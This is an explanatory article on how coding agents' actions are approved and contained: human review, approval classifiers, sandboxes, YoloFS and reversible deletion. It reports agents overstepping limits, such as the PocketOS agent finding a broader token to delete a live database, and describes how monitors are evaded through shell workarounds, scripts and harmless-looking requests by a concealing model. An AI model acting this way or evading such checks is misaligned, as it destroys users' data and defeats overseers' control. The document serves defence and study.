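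A third group set rules beforehand that allowed, forbade or required approval for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They required approval in 114 of their 140 rules, then approved about two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, although the third group let the most unrequested actions through. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system is protecting the user.

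Ting Yan's participants supervised one scripted day and risked no money or data of their own. Later recruits all joined the third group, but the result was similar among those recruited earlier.

### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent that Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. These high approval rates don't by themselves show that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9 per cent. The increase could also mean that the agent now proposes better commands.

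The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan sets out the whole approach in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The difference between 39 and 3 per cent shows that people will push back when an agent asks them a question they understand and care about. It doesn't measure how well they recognise danger, because they may also reject a plan simply to improve it.

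Many users turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing any command.

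For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise agent developers against treating users' approval choices as lasting preferences, and suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Participants also varied their scrutiny with time pressure, trust and the importance of the task, so a permission given in a hurry may not match what the same person would want the next day.

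In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code can't make up for approving a deletion carelessly, because the deletion may leave no trace in the finished code.

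Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approving actions either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Awareness may not be the cause, because people who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. But the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so it can't show how many dangerous commands they missed.

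### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People pay less attention to approval requests when they see many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Almost every request an agent makes is for something harmless, so a user who reads it carefully usually spends a few extra seconds and reaches the same decision as one who doesn't. After dozens of these requests, users can start clicking "approve" out of habit.

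People had a similar problem with permission requests on mobile phones long before coding agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that listed what an app could access before a user installed it. Only 17 per cent of participants in their laboratory study paid attention to permissions during installation. In a separate survey, only 3 per cent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. People who are shown a request may therefore not read it, or may read it without understanding it.

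Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking its output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Some participants had a usually accurate computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

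Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they may do little about automation bias. A user who has watched an agent work correctly for a month has good reason to expect its next command to be correct. If a new model makes one serious mistake in 10,000 commands instead of one in 1,000, the user gets even less practice at spotting mistakes. Less careful review could therefore cancel out part of the benefit of a better model.

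Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to watch the work as a whole instead of approving each step. Someone watching this way can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but has little protection against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds, as in the PocketOS case.

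### What the command leaves out

Even a rested and suspicious reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove the results of an earlier build and build the program again. The instructions for both steps are in a file called a Makefile. The permission prompt is the same whether the `clean` step deletes only the build folder, as it does in one project, or the source code and Git history, as it does in another.

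Wu, Chen and colleagues tested how much this missing information matters. They created 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a file, and made a harmless version of each task with the same request and command. A language model that judged the commands without seeing their effects blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions. When the model also received a list of what each command had done in a trial run, it blocked only 1.0 per cent of them, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 per cent.

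The reviewer in this experiment was a model, so the figures don't apply directly to people. But a person who sees only `make clean && make` must also choose between refusing a lot of harmless work and accepting an unknown risk, unless they work out what the Makefile does.

An approval prompt can also make a simple change hard to recognise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can change. A sentence naming the file, the old word and the new word would have been much easier to check.

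Some of the losses described earlier would have been easier to catch than others. A careful reader might have noticed the name of Shumer's home folder, but `rm -rf "$HOME"` looks the same whether `$HOME` points to a temporary folder or the real one. The developer with the stock-options data would probably have approved a command to clear out his old test copy, since the command would not have shown the links to his working files.

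### When human review is useful

The time a person needs to catch one dangerous command depends on how common such commands are among the prompts and how often the person recognises them. If *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous and *h* is the share of those that the person blocks, then

average number of prompts per dangerous command caught = 1 / (*d* × *h*)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user blocks 13.6 per cent of those, as in Anthropic's test. The user will catch about one dangerous prompt in every 7,350 prompts, which takes around 20 hours at ten seconds each. Now suppose permission settings have removed most of the harmless requests, so one prompt in 20 is dangerous, and the user spends a minute on each prompt and blocks half of the dangerous ones. The user will catch one in every 40 prompts, which takes 40 minutes. All the numbers except the 13.6 per cent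 are invented to illustrate why review works better when an agent asks about few actions and the user has time to check each one.

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people more careful. Ting Yan's second group saw ten prompts and was no more careful than the first group, which saw 18. The first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Eight seconds may be enough to decide whether to buy travel insurance, but it isn't enough to find out whether a folder holds the only copy of something. A prompt that included the reason for the request and any missing information would give the user something specific to check.

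People also need to see what the action will affect. Before an agent frees disk space, it could list the folders it would delete, with their sizes, when they were last changed and whether another copy exists. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected lists of changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful, but the finding fits the idea that people review commands better when they have something concrete to examine.

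Reviewers are probably more careful when they have something to lose, which is the main reason to doubt that the 13.6 per cent applies to every workplace. But developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Human review is therefore most useful for occasional, consequential decisions, such as whether to delete a customer database, when the reviewer knows the data and can check the target. It is much less useful as a routine step before every command. Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems is consistent with this.

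### Oversight of task-specific systems

Developers can count a classifier's errors and read a script's rule before deployment, so a task-specific system may need fewer approvals while it runs. Inspecting a sample of its decisions each week could replace many of those approvals.

But people don't necessarily supervise a narrow system better when they do have to approve its decisions. The computer aid in the flight experiment had a narrow job, and its good record was part of the reason people supervised it poorly. In the earlier example of a file classifier with a stricter threshold, the user needed 49 of the 1,849 files selected for deletion. A reviewer would have to find about one mistake in every 38 files, most of which would look like obvious rubbish, so both fatigue and automation bias are likely.

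How much oversight a system needs depends more on the harm it can cause, and whether anyone can reverse it, than on how many kinds of task it can do. The European Union's AI Act likewise bases its requirement for human oversight on how people use a system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they should remain aware of automation bias. A single approval button would do little to meet these aims if the person pressing it couldn't tell what the system was about to do.

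The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure. A small model that ranks applicants can therefore fall under the human-oversight requirement in Article 14, while a general-purpose agent that clears space on a personal laptop normally doesn't. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but those don't require a person to approve an agent's commands.

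The high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Even after those dates, Article 14 will leave developers, employers and users to decide when most coding agents ask for approval.

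## Whether a second model can approve commands

With Anthropic's auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review, users can leave most approvals to a second model. In Anthropic's experiment, the approval classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. Its protection in real work depends on how often it misses a dangerous action and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

### How auto mode decides

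In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the approval classifier. Tools that only read files or search code run immediately. So does anything the user's rules allow, although Claude Code ignores very broad rules in this mode, such as one that allows any Python program. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because Anthropic expects users to be able to review them in a version control system such as Git. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

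The classifier is a language model with a long prompt that lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, and a few exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists as required. The prompt also instructs the model to compare each action with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user's messages cover it.

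The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the output of its commands. Leaving out the output keeps most planted text away from the classifier, but it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried leaving out the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

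The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it then reasons about the action before making the final decision.

This classifier has only one job, but it runs on a general-purpose model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its first results. Anthropic defines the job in a prompt and changes the wording to adjust how strict the classifier is. The classifier can therefore judge commands its developers didn't anticipate, but it can also misunderstand a request, like any other language model.

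### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the classifier did on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check would have stopped.

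The classifier allowed about 9 of the 52 actions, a false-negative rate of 17 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 per cent.

That interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic also adjusted the quick check using its collection of overeager actions, so the classifier may do worse on actions outside that collection.

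The false-positive rate is less of a problem. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be false alarms, but a false alarm usually requires only another attempt.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent then force-pushes. This replaces the history on the shared server, which the user never mentioned, and can erase other people's work. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

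The classifier's prompt already covers this problem. Under its rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. But the classifier sometimes fails to apply its instructions, just as the PocketOS agent failed to follow its own. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The request "Free some disk space" is difficult to judge for the same reason. The user has agreed to some deletion, and the classifier has to decide whether that includes a particular folder of old videos. A malware scanner doesn't have this problem, because whether a file is malware doesn't depend on what the user said.

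Actions the user never approved can also look authorised when an agent gives part of its work to a helper agent, because the helper receives the first agent's instructions in place of a user's message. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the agent hands over the work, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and again when the results come back.

### A test with 128 ambiguous requests

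A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" can be ambiguous, because a job with almost the same name may belong to a colleague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 similar requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. The researchers decided beforehand which items each request authorised, and ran the tests in sandboxes with imitation command-line tools.

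| | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, which it doesn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The overall false-negative rate of 81 per cent is nearly five times Anthropic's 17 per cent, but Ji and colleagues don't think the two figures conflict. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, whereas the 128 requests were a deliberate stress test in which authorised and unauthorised items looked alike. Like a model's score on SABER, the 81 per cent is therefore not an everyday rate.

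The higher figure also includes file edits that never reached the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it often edited the file where the simulation recorded its jobs or stored objects. Removing an entry from that file counted as deleting the object. Editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a real cloud service, so these results may exaggerate the danger. But some companies manage their servers through such files, and an unchecked edit to one could later remove something real.

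The classifier still allowed 70 per cent of the unauthorised changes it did check. Ji and colleagues point out that the classifier would need to reason about the state of the system to verify whether an action was authorised. It doesn't receive the output that shows who owns a job, so it often has little information beyond the item's name and the size of the operation. It blocked unauthorised changes more often when the request covered many items than when it named only one, although differences between the tasks explain part of this.

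One task, removing stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the false-negative rate would have been about 64 per cent.

Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 safely completed 38 of the same 128 tasks with permission checks switched off and 42 with auto mode. Each task was run only once, so this small gain could easily be due to chance. The classifier did help with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32.

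Another Claude model judged whether each change was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results are for auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports that its miss rate in tests by Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested auto mode, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so their results are evidence about auto mode's design rather than about Anthropic's models. Of 682 SABER tasks, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7 per cent without any approval. Of their 102 tasks in which a routine command had the hidden effect of destroying a file, 62.7 per cent ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6 per cent without approval. The runs without approval used a different harness, so the comparison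 is only approximate.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with one that received a report of what each command had done in a trial run. With the same models and harness, harm in the tasks with hidden destruction fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Most of the misses in those tasks evidently came from a lack of information that no change to the prompt could have supplied.

The same study tested three models trained specifically to judge safety, which are closer to the task-specific systems some people would prefer. With these as checkers, between 16.0 and 18.8 per cent of the SABER tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with auto mode. Of the tasks with hidden destruction, between 62.7 and 94.1 per cent ended in harm, and one of the three models, Qwen3Guard, blocked no commands. The specialised models also had to judge from text alone, so the test doesn't show how they would do with better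 information, but it suggests that specialised training can't make up for not knowing what a command does.

The choice of model still matters when the checker has better information. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the trial-run reports to a weaker general-purpose model, 33.3 per cent of the tasks with hidden destruction ended in harm, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna in the same harness. Using a small, cheap model as the checker may therefore be a poor way to save money.

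### Harm in real sessions

To estimate how much harm auto mode prevents in everyday use, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

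Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Serious harm means harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had a lower rate of harm at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This is the best available evidence that auto mode reduces harm in practice, but it isn't proof. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two groups at random. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or worked on less dangerous tasks, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. If sessions in auto mode ran longer, that could have the opposite effect, because there were more opportunities for something to go wrong.

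The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 6 in each group caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6 and 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either group, so outsiders can't rule this out or calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

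The model's grades may contain errors too. The comparison would still be useful if the model made the same errors in both groups, but it may have graded actions more leniently when the log included a classifier's approval. Researchers could check for this by having people grade a sample of the sessions without knowing the permission mode.

Anthropic also describes individual successes. In one long internal session, Claude tried to stop programs in about two thousand containers on a computer cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Auto mode can therefore prevent a very expensive mistake, but the announcement doesn't include a comparable list of mistakes that got through.

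### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that a separate Codex agent can answer these requests in place of the user. The reviewer doesn't check anything the sandbox already permits, so an agent could use `rm` to delete a file in the user's working folder without review. Auto mode would send the same command to its classifier.

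| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions checked** | Shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| **Information received** | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's messages and tool outputs |
| **Overeager actions missed in the company's own test** | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
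| **Response to repeated blocks** | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewing model should read. Auto-review's model receives command outputs, so it might detect that a job belongs to someone else. It can also look up missing information, although OpenAI says it rarely does. This access also leaves it more exposed to planted text and to the agent's own justifications.

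*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer model, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped 720 times.

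Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, but this doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Auto-review also refused 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack, but only 90.2 per cent when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletion. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review allowed the rest mostly because it didn't consider the harm serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, though people who had lost files might consider the harm more serious.

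### Shared blind spots

A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and the second model misses 17 of them. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that both models share. If the second model misses 80 per cent of those 40 and 10 per cent of the other 60, it misses 38 in total.

Two models may make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly. Ji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and Anthropic said the classifier used the same model. Auto-review likewise uses one OpenAI model to check another. But in the test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the agent and the classifier came from different companies and still missed most of the hidden destruction. A checker from another company can't tell what a script will do without seeing its contents. None of these studies compared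 a checker from the agent's own model family with an equally capable one from another family, so it isn't clear how much similar training matters.

A separate checker is probably better at catching overeager actions than honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The checker has no task to complete, so it doesn't have the same reason to excuse a shortcut. But when the agent makes an honest mistake, the checker may share its false assumption. In the Codex deletions, for example, a checker could also have assumed that `HOME` still pointed to the temporary folder.

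A model that deliberately concealed its aims would be even harder to catch. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check. Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it, also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### Live systems

Since introducing auto mode, Anthropic has advised careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and the results from Ji and colleagues support this advice. The classifier blocked 34.8 per cent of authorised changes to live or shared systems, compared with 9.2 per cent in low-risk settings, but still allowed 74.7 per cent of unauthorised changes to these systems.

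Users' own ask rules still apply in auto mode, according to Anthropic's configuration instructions, so users don't have to rely on the classifier to recognise a high-stakes change. A company could use auto mode for everyday programming but require a person's approval for the command that changes its live database. However, an agent that reached the database through a script could still avoid such a rule.

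## Limiting permissions and making deletion reversible

People and approval classifiers both miss some dangerous commands when reviewing them before they run. Other protections don't rely on recognising these commands. They either prevent the agent from deleting certain things or keep a copy of whatever it deletes.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic believes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. By May 2026, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. Limiting the possible damage also protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, which is its main advantage over improving the model's judgement.

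### Separate accounts and narrow tokens

The operating system checks an account's permissions before it removes a file. If an agent runs under its own account that can change only one project folder, it can't delete the user's photographs, whatever command it writes. But the new account also lacks the user's settings, programs and logins, so someone has to set up whatever the agent needs.

The cloud version of Codex goes further by running the agent on OpenAI's machines instead of the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has access to passwords and tokens there only while it sets up the project, and removes them before the agent starts work.

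On a remote service, the token determines what the agent can do. Abdelwahab explains that a customer can restrict a Railway project token to one environment, such as staging. With only a staging token, the PocketOS agent presumably could not have deleted the live database. But that agent searched for another token when it ran into a problem, so a narrow token protects the data only if the agent can't find a broader one.

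Railway also offers a connection for AI tools that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the connection uses short-lived tokens. An agent that also has a shell could still send its own request with a token from a forgotten file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

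### Lists of forbidden commands

A list of forbidden commands is easy to get around because it checks a command's wording, not the files it will affect. Someone who blocks `rm` might not think of `rsync -a --delete empty/ photos/`, which deletes everything in the `photos` folder by making it match an empty one. The command `> thesis.txt` empties a file without naming any program.

Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed for this reason. In another 77, the agent could use the shell to get around the limits on the harness's own file tools. For example, if the harness stopped its file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent could still print the contents with the command `cat`.

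Longer lists of rules have not solved the problem. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, Codex had 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot in Visual Studio Code had 122 in about 5,600. Broader rules also block useful work. A rule against all Python programs would prevent deletions by Python, but it would also prevent most of a Python programmer's work. A list can still catch common accidents with little effort, but it can't reliably limit what an agent deletes.

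### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system applies the limits when a program tries to change a file. `rm`, a Python script and a program the agent has just compiled all need the operating system to delete a file, so the same limits apply to them and to any programs they start.

Not all coding agents provide this protection by default. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot left users to turn it on, and OpenCode had none. The table gives the defaults for Codex and Claude Code, from OpenAI's page and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* as of mid-2026.

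| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox** | On | Off until the user enables it |
| **Where commands can write** | The working folder and temporary folders | The working folder |
| **Internet access for commands** | Off | Asks the first time a command needs a new site |
| **When the sandbox blocks a command** | Can ask to run it outside | Can ask to run it outside, unless the user disables this |
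| **Windows** | Has its own sandbox | Works only inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows |

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. In Claude Code, turning on auto mode does not turn on the sandbox, which limits what a command can access after the classifier has allowed it.

Codex also makes a project's `.git` folder read-only, so a bad clean-up command can't destroy the project's saved history. With that protection, the developer who lost his stock-options files and the contents of his Git repository could have recovered any files he had saved in the repository. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

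Some of Claude Code's defaults are weaker than a user might expect. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though users can change a setting to make it stop instead. Commands inside the sandbox can also read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers usually keep cloud credentials and login keys, unless users block those files themselves. Codex also lets users make chosen files unreadable, and OpenAI suggests doing this for local secrets.

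A sandbox can also get in the way of ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports of sandboxes that fit poorly with users' work, including some that blocked tests, builds or graphics processor use. When a harness keeps offering to run blocked commands outside the sandbox, some users turn the sandbox off. OpenAI has seen people switch to full-access mode out of the same frustration, and most of the Codex deletions of July 2026 happened in that mode. The Decoder reports that OpenAI began steering users toward safer modes after those deletions. A slightly looser sandbox may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one, because users are more likely to leave it on.

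### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that delays all changes, whereas a sandbox blocks some and lets the rest take effect immediately. In one of their test tasks, the user asks the agent to clean up a project with a script, and the script deletes the project's README file as well as the build files.

1. The agent runs the script inside YoloFS, where it sees the computer's files in their usual places.
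2. When the script deletes the README, YoloFS marks the file as missing in a map of the files, which it keeps in memory. The real file stays on the disk. If the script edits a file, YoloFS saves the edited version separately, and if the script renames one, only the map changes.
3. YoloFS writes every change to a journal and adds a marker at the end of each command. The marker serves as a snapshot.
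4. The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and finds the README on it.
5. The agent can return to the marker before the script ran. YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild the map as it was then. It keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was the mistake.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or aborts, which discards them. The agent can't do either.

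Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so by default YoloFS requires the user's approval before a command accesses anything in the home directory outside the project. The prompt shows the file and the requested operation, and the program waits for the answer. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS denies access. The user can save the decision as a rule that applies to every command accessing that location.

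One drawback of this design is that cleaning up a full disk frees no space until the user commits, because the real files stay on the disk until then. Edited copies take up additional space. After the commit, YoloFS no longer protects the deleted files.

### What the YoloFS experiments found

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged a small project. Some commands were readable scripts, some called a chain of other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the tasks with and without YoloFS.

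Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it disassembled the compiled program and asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In one of these, without being told to look for destructive changes, it noticed that a code style checker had deleted two files, identified this as unusual and restored the previous snapshot.

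In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. YoloFS still held the changes, so a user could have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as successes because the real files remained intact, but no person took part. A real user might have accepted the agent's explanation and committed the changes.

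The sample is also small. For 8 successes in 11 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 94 per cent. Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

A second experiment used 112 simple jobs, such as copying or deleting a file, to test whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99 per cent of them with YoloFS and 98 per cent without, and YoloFS reduced the average number of times it interrupted the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per job. Codex in its usual sandbox completed every job, also with 0.4 interruptions per job. YoloFS therefore reduces interruptions compared with only some of the alternatives, and the case for choosing it over a good sandbox depends on its ability to undo changes.

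YoloFS read and wrote a large file at within 2 per cent of the speed of an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a longer test that involved building and editing the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. Unlike Yan's system, which copies the whole working folder, YoloFS copies a file only when a program opens it for writing. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, and only for agents that someone has connected to it.

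### Restoring one change without losing later work

Restoring a complete snapshot is simple, but it also erases every change made after the snapshot was taken. If an agent deletes a folder on Monday and the user notices on Thursday, restoring the whole disk from a snapshot taken just before the deletion would recover the folder but erase three days of writing.

*EvoUndo* (2026) measured this problem for agents that modify their own harness rather than users' files. In each of 300 tasks, the system had to undo an earlier change while keeping a later one. EvoUndo relies on a small recovery program that a language model writes in advance.

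| | Undid the earlier change and kept the later one |
|---|---:|
| EvoUndo, changes to different parts of the harness | 243 of 300 (81.0%) |
| EvoUndo, changes to the same part | 131 of 300 (43.7%) |
| Complete snapshot | 0 of 300 |

Restoring a complete snapshot always removes the later change, so the snapshots were bound to fail. EvoUndo's recovery programs took 0.05 milliseconds to run on average, not counting the time the language model took to write them. However, they were wrong more than half the time when both changes affected the same part.

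Saving the earlier state of only the affected parts was the strongest method when the system knew exactly which parts those were. This method suits deleted files because a filesystem can record which files a command removed, then restore them and leave the rest of the disk alone. Overwritten files are harder to restore because the user may have edited the new version in the meantime.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

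A deletion can also be reversed if the service waits before carrying it out. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay on deleting volumes through the dashboard would also apply to volumes deleted by programs. It said that a single web request shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

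The new rule applies no matter who sent the request or why. It would have given Crane two days to cancel the deletion, and Railway wouldn't have needed to recover the data from its disaster copies. His customers would still have lost the service until he canceled the deletion.

Delayed deletion can confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, reported that volumes still appeared in the list after repeated attempts to delete them. Railway replied that it had queued the deletion and emailed a link for cancelling it. An agent could also assume that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful command, so the service's response should state plainly that the deletion is pending. The email is also a useful safeguard, since it tells the owner about a deletion that the agent might not mention.

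The delay also uses storage. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer complained that a deleted volume still counted toward the account's limit and prevented a new installation. A longer delay would prolong this problem, but 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

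A delay before permanent deletion is unsuitable when the purpose is to get rid of the data. Someone erasing a customer's medical details may need them removed immediately, including from the holding area and the backups.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. A program running under the user's account can delete files on an external drive that is always connected, just as it can in any other folder. Deleting a file from a folder that synchronises with an online service can also delete it from the user's other devices, although many services keep deleted files for a while.

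A separate machine can collect the backup copies, so the agent's computer holds no password for them and a stray command or token can't reach them. Some storage services can also block deletion of a copy until a set date, even if its owner requests it.

The backup also has to be recent, and someone has to try restoring from it, as the cases of PocketOS and the Swedish television show made clear. With a daily backup, a deletion can still destroy a day's work. Frequent snapshots on the same machine reduce that loss, and a backup stored elsewhere protects the data if the agent destroys the snapshots too.

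### One clean-up job in three designs

Suppose Ana keeps old versions of her program in `/home/ana/app/builds` and asks an agent to remove the ones she no longer needs. The same general-purpose model could do this job in three ways.

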